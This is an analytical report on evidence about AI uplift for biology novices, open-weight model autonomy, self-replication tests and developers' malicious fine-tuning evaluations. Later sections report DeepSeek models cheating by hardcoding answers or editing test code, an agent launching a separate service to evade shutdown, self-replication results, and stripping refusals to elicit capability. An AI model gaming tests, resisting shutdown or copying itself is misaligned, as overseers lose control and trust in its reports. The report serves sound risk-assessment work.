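Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (an LLM is a large language model). The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods. It allowed 76 of them to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial matches the use of open-weight models more closely than that of publicly available closed models.

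Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks used low-risk materials and modeled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. They received only the goal of each task and had to find a method and choose materials themselves. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

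The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |

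The group with AI models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The difference for growing cells came close, and it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. That second result deserves less weight, because leaving out people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment created. The group with AI models also finished growing cells about six days sooner.

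The models also seem to have helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with AI models completed every step except the final step of assembling DNA. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after the trial because so few people had finished the harder tasks, so the result is only suggestive.

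### What "no significant difference" means

A result is not statistically significant when chance could easily have produced it, whether because there is no effect or because the trial was too small to detect one. The 95% interval, here 0.24 to 2.62, helps to distinguish these cases. The data are compatible with any effect from AI models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

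The interval is wide because only nine people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of about 2.1, which is still inside the interval. They calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 17%.

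The trial is more informative about the absolute difference, which is also more useful for judging whether mid-2025 models suddenly enabled large numbers of beginners to do this work. The same counts make an increase of more than about seven percentage points unlikely and practically rule out the 22-point increase the trial was planned around. More than nine in ten novices failed, whether or not they had AI models.

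The result also differed from what people expected. Before it was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% without AI models and 27% with them. One of the trial's organizers, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

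### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which text can't easily convey. Both groups said YouTube helped more than any single AI model, which fits this explanation because a video can show a technique.

But some of the failures began with wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Hands-on skill had seemed to be the main obstacle because, in the original count, 56 participants with AI models had requested the right DNA for the assembly task but only 12 completed it. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, some of them wrong. The notebooks showed that only 29 people used both the right DNA and a suitable method in their last attempt.

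If 12 of 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, rather than the 21% implied by 12 of 56. The 41% is probably an upper estimate, because people who chose the DNA correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, choosing the DNA is purely a computer task, and the models could have been expected to help with it.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but they tested the models' advice, not a new group of novices.

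Participants also may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Of those with access, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help explain why an experiment failed. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have been enough.

### Planning and computer-based tasks

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Specialists at Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. People with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as much as those with only the internet. Every participant, with or without a model, made at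 least one critical error.

Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was just under 2.8 times, which was one reason Anthropic adopted precautionary safeguards. No model could have reached five times in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and a perfect score is only four times that. A ratio that depends so heavily on the control group's score is a poor measure of danger, especially when the groups are this small.

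*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, including SecureBio's four written tests. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI models. Another 47, who could program, each typically did one longer task, either with or without the models. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

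Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had an expert score. But *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so novices with AI models still got most answers wrong. The written results also come from only ten people.

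The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices therefore failed to use the models' full ability even before any laboratory work, because they asked the wrong questions or overruled correct answers.

### Why the trials disagree

All three trials used models from about the same period.

| Trial | Task | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Written plan | Average score 25% | Average score 63% (Opus 4) |
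| Zhang and colleagues | Computer-based problems | About 5% correct | About 17% correct |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished |

Differences in scoring explain some of the disagreement. Plans earned marks for each good part, while the main laboratory measure required completing all three tasks. If Anthropic had counted only plans without a critical error, both groups would have scored zero. AI models look more helpful in the laboratory trial when it is scored step by step.

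Models also do less of the work in the laboratory than on a written question or plan, where a participant can copy the model's text and hand it in. In the laboratory, the participant still has to act on the text, and an error in it may waste a week. Novices are poorly equipped to catch such errors. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of whether models can plan DNA assembly from start to finish, found that failed plans usually read as complete and well reasoned, and that only someone who already knew the work would see the mistake. Unlike a written plan, though, a failed experiment shows that something was wrong, and Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts.

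People with more training may therefore gain more than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with basic university training can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. But there appears to be no published laboratory trial with experts, so the laboratory evidence covers novices, the group least able to use a model's advice. Trials with experts are hard to run, according to METR's article, because experts are difficult to recruit, success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight.

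### RAND's argument about 2024 models

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models from 2024 had already raised this risk. Their three examples were ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is open-weight. If they are right, since 2024 anyone has been able to download a model with dangerous skills.

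They mainly dispute the belief that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. They break technical work down into elements, such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that a model can describe each one in words. They report conversations in which all three models gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They also cite the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who built a bomb in 2011 without scientific training. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory methods used with animal viruses.

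The laboratory trial gives this view of tacit knowledge some support. More than half of the novices with only the internet grew cells, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an earlier pilot in which all eight participants did surprisingly well on basic procedures, and those with Claude did no better than the rest. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) also distinguishes manual techniques, which people can learn in days or weeks, from diagnosing unfamiliar failures, which takes years to learn.

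The claim that the models raised the risk is weaker. Brent and McKelvey did not compare people using a model with people using only the internet, and nobody tried to follow the guidance in a laboratory. Breivik had no AI model, so his case shows what a determined person can learn from the internet rather than what a model adds. His is also a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and people who tried and failed are mostly unknown.

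The 2025 trial also counts against the claim. Its participants had stronger models than Llama 3.1 405B and still often received wrong advice. Brent and McKelvey may have got better answers because they knew what to ask. If so, their conversations show what a well-informed user could obtain in 2024, not what a novice could.

Other researchers had reached the opposite conclusion about models of that period. A 2024 study by RAND itself found that the language models then available did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Hooker and co-authors, some of them at the AI company Cohere, judged that the existing literature showed no immediate risk. They also described much of that literature as speculative or limited in method, which makes it weak evidence of safety as well as of danger.

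### From closed models to open-weight ones

In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the laboratory trial. If models with similar scores help novices to a similar degree, V4 Pro would give a novice at most modest help in the laboratory, but considerable help with plans and written problems. Older and weaker open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 405B, would give less.

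But test scores have been a poor guide to uplift so far. The models in the laboratory trial had already beaten experts on written tests. In Anthropic's results, Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, on SecureBio's virology test but gave slightly more uplift in the planning trial (1.70 times compared with 1.53). The groups were too small for that difference to mean much, but it at least shows that the virology score can't be converted into a number for uplift.

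The comparison also no longer covers the best open-weight models. Kimi K3 performs about as well as closed models from 2026 on routine laboratory methods, so it is probably stronger than anything the trial's participants used. The reassuring laboratory result may therefore not hold for K3, particularly if newer models no longer make the errors that held novices back.

Direct evidence on open-weight models is scarce. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed only one trial among seven leading developers, Anthropic's, and none for DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The list may be incomplete, since Meta has mentioned uplift testing of its Llama models. In the blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (September 2026), a molecular biologist graded reports on a harmless question about preparing clinical samples. The best reports from Kimi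 K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 85%, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5. These scores are only a small hint about the quality of open-weight answers, since they come from one question and one grader, and they don't measure what a novice could do with the answers.

Adding an open-weight model to a future trial should be fairly easy. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but METR's article says most of the costs are fixed and including another model is straightforward. The article proposes running such trials about every six months, with quicker tests for each new model, and relying on developers to tighten safeguards if a trial finds a problem. That works for closed models, but an open-weight model would have to go through the trial before its release.

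## How far can open-weight models act on their own?

Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. This matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model released more than eight months earlier. METR does not appear to have published an autonomy estimate for any open-weight model since, and neither UK AISI nor CAISI seems to have published an autonomy test of Kimi K3. Any assessment for 2026 therefore relies on indirect evidence. There is far more evidence on hacking than on autonomy.

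Autonomy tests measure three things: whether a model can keep working on a long task, whether it has the skills to copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running, and whether it can do AI research. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, an early study by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues from the group that became METR, focused on copying. It used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the combined ability to acquire resources, make copies and deal with unexpected problems. A model that does well on long software tasks doesn't necessarily have all of these skills.

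### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The model is usually several times faster when it succeeds, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean it can work alone for an hour.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that shows how the success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

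odds of success = (h / t)^k

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the odds are 1, which is a 50% chance.

Suppose a model attempts 30 tasks, with these invented results:

| Time a person needs | Tasks solved | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 of 10 | 4 |
| 1 hour | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 2 of 10 | 1/4 |

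A curve with h = 1 hour and k = 1 fits these results exactly. The model's 50% horizon is one hour, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Kimi K2 Thinking's actual figures are similar, at 58 and 12 minutes.

A few tasks can change the estimated horizon considerably. If the model in the example had solved four of the four-hour tasks instead of two, its horizon would have risen from 60 minutes to about 97, even though it did no better on the hour-long tasks. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* describes the opposite effect for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model solved nearly 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes because it solved none of those that take two to four hours. The post argues that 14 samples are far too few to support conclusions about open and closed models.

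METR (2026) estimates that its time horizons are often off by a factor of two in either direction, because its suite has only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. The horizons also apply only to the kind of work in the suite. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

### Estimates for open-weight models

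In June 2025, METR published results for six DeepSeek and Qwen models, giving each model eight runs at 131 of the tasks. It concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the frontier models of late 2024. Wikipedia's *METR* lists METR's later figures for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, but without error ranges. The table compares each open-weight model with the closed model with the nearest horizon.

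| Open-weight model | Released | 50% horizon | Error range | Nearest closed model | Closed model older by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2 min | 1–5 min | None close | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 min | 2–11 min | GPT-4, 5 min | 18 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 min | 9–35 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), 18 min | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 min | 14–51 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 29 min | 3 months |
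| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 min | 11–42 min | o1-preview, 22 min | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 min | 13–64 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 29 min | 7 months |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 45 min | – | o1, 41 min | 8 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 min | – | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 56 min | 8 months |

The lag seems to grow during 2025, from three months to eight, but the estimates are too rough to be sure. The leading models' horizon has doubled every four to seven months, depending on the period, so if one model's horizon is off by a factor of two, the lag can be off by four to seven months. The errors partly cancel when two models take the same tasks, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. Kimi's lag is just under seven months when counted from the first closed models to score higher, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

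Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the lag less than it affects the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that lengthens every model's horizon by a similar proportion has little effect on which models have matching horizons.

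A longer horizon also doesn't always require a proportional gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI models between about two and 30 minutes of human time, but get steadily more difficult after that. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Most of the open-weight models in the table have horizons between about two and 30 minutes, so their rise from two minutes to 27 in seven months was less impressive than it looks, and DeepSeek's four models may differ very little in ability.

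By the same reasoning, Kimi K2 Thinking was far behind the newest closed models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out two weeks later, had a horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes on the same version of the suite. On a revised version, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

Running a weaker model more than once may not close such a gap. The blogger louismegatron calculated that Chinese open-weight models, given two attempts each, could equal the best American models of their time and still cost less. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, in which case a second attempt would raise a 50% success rate to 75%. But METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If an open-weight model followed this pattern and solved the mixed tasks half the time, a second attempt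 would raise its success rate from 50% to only 58%.

METR's log of updates through May 2026 lists no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since. Willison (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. That index doesn't measure time horizons, but a model with that score probably has a horizon well above one hour. CAISI's program-rewriting test, PortBench, is closer to what METR measures, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap behind Claude Opus 4.6 was among its largest on that test.

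### AI research

METR's RE-Bench tests research engineering, such as practical work to improve AI systems. PulseAugur's *METR*, a machine-written summary of METR's reports, reports that DeepSeek-V3 did about as well on AI research tasks as Claude 3 Opus, and DeepSeek-R1 about as well as GPT-4o. Those closed models were almost ten and eight months older, respectively. On the full set of tasks, V3 and R1 were only six and three months behind, so research may have been a relative weakness of open-weight models in early 2025. The summary gives no scores or error ranges, and both DeepSeek models are now old.

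The newest research tests also show that even the leading models still have major limitations. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

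These results fit the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. A high coding score is therefore weak evidence that an open-weight model could run a research project, though the model may still do much of the programming.

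### Skills for copying themselves to other computers

The most detailed public test of self-replication is *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at UK AISI. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover four requirements: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights off the system that stores them, starting the copy on other machines and keeping it running for a long time. UK AISI ran the tasks in a closed environment and simulated outside services where possible.

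*RepliBench* found that five frontier models succeeded at many of the component tasks of self-replication, but concluded that they did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. UK AISI tested the components separately and never tested the whole process. A model that fails at a necessary component can't replicate itself, but one that succeeds at all of them might still fail to combine them, as many models do in simulated network attacks.

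AISI reported that the success rate across its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These figures track the best models of each period and don't include a separate result for open-weight models. Public RepliBench scores are out of date. According to the *RepliBench* page on the tracking site TakeOverBench, the score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, is 68% and has not been updated for 13 months.

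Open-weight models don't need to steal their weights, because anyone can download them. The total score doesn't reflect this advantage. The models still need computers to run on, and it would be much harder to find hardware for a copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 than for a copy of a small one. The hardware's owner would also be more likely to notice the missing capacity or the bill.

The boldest claims about open-weight models came from Fudan University. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported that agents built on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B had copied themselves. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported self-replication in 11 of 32 systems. The Fudan researchers said they had followed the same evaluation protocol as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had found minimal risk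 in their own models.

METR's results suggest that the copying was not very difficult. METR estimated Qwen2.5-72B's time horizon at five minutes, so the model would usually have failed at longer software tasks. An agent that copies itself in a test environment also doesn't have to pay for a server, get past security or keep the copy running while somebody tries to remove it. The Fudan researchers warned that a chain of copies could lead to an "AI species" beyond human control. Each new copy would need another machine, and the Fudan result is weak evidence that a 2024 model could have obtained one.

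RepliBench and the Fudan tests measure how well a model can copy itself, but not how likely it is to do so when nobody has asked. That likelihood matters a great deal for accidents but hardly matters for deliberate misuse, because a person who has downloaded a model can tell it to copy itself.

### Copying and rule-breaking without instructions

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tried to measure this tendency in an agent that manages services on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. The instructions don't mention copying, but heavy demand or a shortage of resources may give the agent a reason to copy itself.

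The 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* added the threat of shutdown to its tests. In one case, an outside process kept removing copies of the agent's service. Adding more copies could not solve the problem for long, so the agent launched a separate service with the same software and settings. The laboratory described this as an escape mechanism and a form of self-preservation.

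A simpler explanation is that the agent was doing its job. Launching another instance is a standard way to keep a service available, and a human engineer might have done the same. The agent already had control of the cluster, so the case doesn't show that it could have reached a computer it had no access to. The laboratory chose the case as one of three to illustrate failures, so it also doesn't show how often agents behave this way. AISI's review of its tests up to 2025 found no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. That finding is compatible with this case if models copy themselves only when it helps with an assigned goal.

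The independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, which found that the model refused few weapons-related requests, also tested for misalignment (behavior that conflicts with what a model's developers or users want). It reported worrying levels of sabotage ability and a tendency to self-replicate, but no sign of long-term malicious goals. The tendency to self-replicate is more relevant to accidents than the ability to sabotage, but a model without a lasting goal would have little reason to keep its copies running or hidden.

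*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two versions of Kimi K3 on misalignment and on whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. Moonshot AI hosted one version with reasoning on and a filter, while another company hosted the other with reasoning off and no filter. Because the host, the reasoning setting and the filter all changed at once, the comparison can't show which one caused any difference in the model's behavior.

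METR's 2025 tests give one of the few counts of open-weight models breaking rules without being told to. DeepSeek-R1-0528 tried to cheat in 15 of its 1,048 runs, and DeepSeek-V3 in 10. The other four models tried two to six times each. Most often, they wrote the expected answers directly into their programs or changed the code that tested their work, despite instructions not to. METR looked closely only at runs its automated monitor marked as highly suspicious, so it may have missed subtler cases. None of the attempts earned full marks, and all were aimed at a better score on the assigned task.

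## What did developers find when they tested their own open models?

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. The altered version scored about the same as or slightly below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High capability level. Other developers have tested less. Meta did not alter Code World Model before testing it, and Z.ai published hacking scores for GLM-5.3 but none for an altered version.

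### Why test more than the released version?

The developer of a closed model can test it with the refusals, filters and monitoring that users will encounter, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it before using it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could get from it through further training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote the framework for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy based in Beijing, and it appeared in November 2026.

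In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested the released version of gpt-oss and an altered one for OpenAI. They used long-form questions about biological threats, on which experts score roughly 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the altered model scored higher than the experts. A developer that tested only the released version would have seen no sign of this capability.

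Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of outsider: ordinary users, skilled developers with modest hardware, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. Only the last two can change a model extensively, and most people can't afford the computing needed to change the largest models. But once one team publishes its altered version, ordinary users can run it without special skill. Tse and colleagues therefore think an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed model.

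One objection is that this standard makes every model look risky, because someone with enough money and data could train almost any model to do something dangerous.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect relevant data and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. An attacker who could build one would gain little from the release. Tse and colleagues also want developers to compare a new model with what is already available, and they ask for only a simplified evaluation of models well below the frontier. The gpt-oss study shows that a model can pass a worst-case test, since even the altered versions were, OpenAI concluded, below its High capability threshold.

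### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. They removed gpt-oss's refusals and gave it extra training, producing one version for biology and another for hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from OpenAI's High threshold in that area and a little more training was unlikely to change that. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

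In biology, they compared the altered model with o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In hacking, they compared it only with o3. The table combines their results with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used a slightly different version of the model.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss and o3 | Altered gpt-oss and open-weight models | Expert reference |
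|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | o3 higher | No clear difference | Altered gpt-oss above 20% |
| Tacit knowledge | Within about a point | Similar to Kimi K2 | All models between 63% and 80% |
| ProtocolQA | o3 higher | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | All models below 42% |
| TroubleshootingBench | o3 higher | Significantly above all three | All models below 36.4% |
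| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Similar | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 | – |
| Professional capture-the-flag tasks | o3 three points higher | – | – |
| Five cyber ranges, without hints | Both 0% | – | – |

On the tacit knowledge test, a strong individual expert scored 63%, and the experts' most common answers taken together scored 80%. Sources disagree about which model did better on that test, but both reported gaps are too small to matter. Wallace and colleagues put the altered model one point above o3, while Zhang puts gpt-oss 1.2 points below o3.

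TroubleshootingBench is the most informative of OpenAI's own biology tests. Scientists wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that weren't available online, then introduced errors for the model to diagnose. A model therefore can't score well by reproducing a published answer. Even without alteration, gpt-oss clearly beat the other open-weight models, but every model scored below a strong expert.

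OpenAI had also tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge of biology by filtering some hazardous material out of its training data and roughly halving the biology data. This seems to have achieved little, since with refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount of biology data. Tse and colleagues cite other studies in which filtering made models much harder to misuse, so OpenAI's cut may have been too small.

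The extra hacking training had little effect. The score on professional tasks rose by an amount that chance could explain, and none of the other methods that Wallace and colleagues tried added more than four percentage points. Removing refusals didn't help because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It failed mostly because it used time and tools poorly, and it often stopped too soon. These are general weaknesses in long tasks, which more hacking practice did not correct.

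Repeated attempts can make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker might manage that many when searching public source code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably alert its owner.

### The outside reviewers

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before release. OpenAI says they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench because the reviewers wanted a test of laboratory errors that was not already online.

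OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted a stronger harness, which picks the best of several attempts, for all the tests. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little further gain.
- They wanted OpenAI to stop using ProtocolQA to judge whether a model had reached High, because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because dropping it would have left a large gap.
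- They wanted a calculation of how much an open-weight model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models hardly ever refuse its mostly harmless test questions, so the calculation would reveal little about truly malicious ones.

The third is the most important for the decision to release. OpenAI was right about its own test questions, but its answer means that those questions can't measure one of the main things an open-weight model offers an attacker. The most cautious closed models now refuse nearly all risky biology requests, so an open-weight model that answers them gives an attacker help those models don't, even if it scores no higher on harmless questions.

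The review was also deliberately narrow. According to METR (2025), OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which ruled out slower evidence such as a laboratory trial with people.

### Does the argument for release hold?

OpenAI argued that its altered versions were close to the most dangerous an outsider could produce. It also argued that they were still less capable than o3, and therefore below OpenAI's High capability threshold, and that similar open-weight models already existed.

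OpenAI used its best training methods, which few attackers in 2025 could have matched. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete. For example, it included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used simple harnesses. A release is also permanent, so an attacker can return to the same weights years later with better methods and data. The study gives a good estimate of what a capable team could have done at the time, which is less than a true worst case.

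On SecureBio's biology tests, the altered model performed about as well as o3, which was probably close to OpenAI's High threshold. When OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High, three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, it said its earlier models were already near that threshold. If open-weight models need a lower threshold, as Tse and colleagues recommend, a model at o3's level might exceed it.

In hacking, the margin was much wider. The altered model could not complete a single cyber range, and neither could o3.

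Some good evidence supports the claim that gpt-oss added little. Wallace and colleagues altered only their own model, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than if they had altered those too. Even so, it led by only a small amount on most biology tests. They concluded that it might add slightly to the biological capability already available.

This conclusion depended partly on timing, however. The altered model beat DeepSeek R1-0528, which was OpenAI's main comparison at first. Two more capable competitors, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out partway through the study, and OpenAI then found that gpt-oss, which was no safer than before, did not significantly advance the state of the art.

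A developer can use the same argument for every new release. If each model only has to be about as capable as the last, a series of small steps can lead to a model that nobody would have released in one step. Wallace and colleagues warn about this, as do Tse and colleagues. Scores have already risen. Meta measured gpt-oss-120b at 41% on the text-only questions of SecureBio's virology test and 48% on its pathogen test. By the end of 2026, the best open-weight scores were 56% and 61%, although the settings differed somewhat.

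Zhang adds that developers often struggle to agree on what to compare a new model with. Equal scores also don't guarantee equal risk, because one model may be easier to run or make fewer things up. Similar models are therefore a reason to think that a release adds little risk, but a developer also needs a fixed limit that doesn't rise with its competitors' scores. OpenAI applied such a limit when it found that gpt-oss was below the High threshold, so that finding is the more important half of its argument.

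### Meta's Code World Model

Meta relied much more on comparison with existing models. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as gpt-oss-120b. Meta tested the model against three other open-weight models and concluded that releasing it would not meaningfully add to cyber or biological risk.

| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
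|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, public hacking tasks | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Meta's private exploit tasks | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| VCT (virology, text only) | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% |
| HPCT (pathogens) | 31.2% | 39.4% | 33.2% | 48.1% |
| MBCT (laboratory methods) | 32.7% | 41.8% | 38.5% | 47.4% |

Each model had ten attempts at every hacking task, with 15 minutes per attempt. No model took full control of any machine in a separate set of ten practice machines, even though Meta told the models what kinds of flaws were present and supplied the result of any step they failed. Code World Model scored about as well as human experts on the three biology tests in the table, but well below gpt-oss. Meta rated Code World Model's risk as "moderate".

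Meta did not test an altered version. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and said it planned to include malicious fine-tuning in future evaluations. The assumption is weak, because a malicious user doesn't need that expertise if someone else has published an altered model.

The omission may also have affected the scores. In some hacking tasks, models described a general approach without attempting it, and Meta thought safety training might have caused this. Meta noticed several such answers from gpt-oss-120b, which solved none of the hardest Cybench tasks. Meta may therefore have underestimated both its own model and gpt-oss-120b, which it was using as a comparison.

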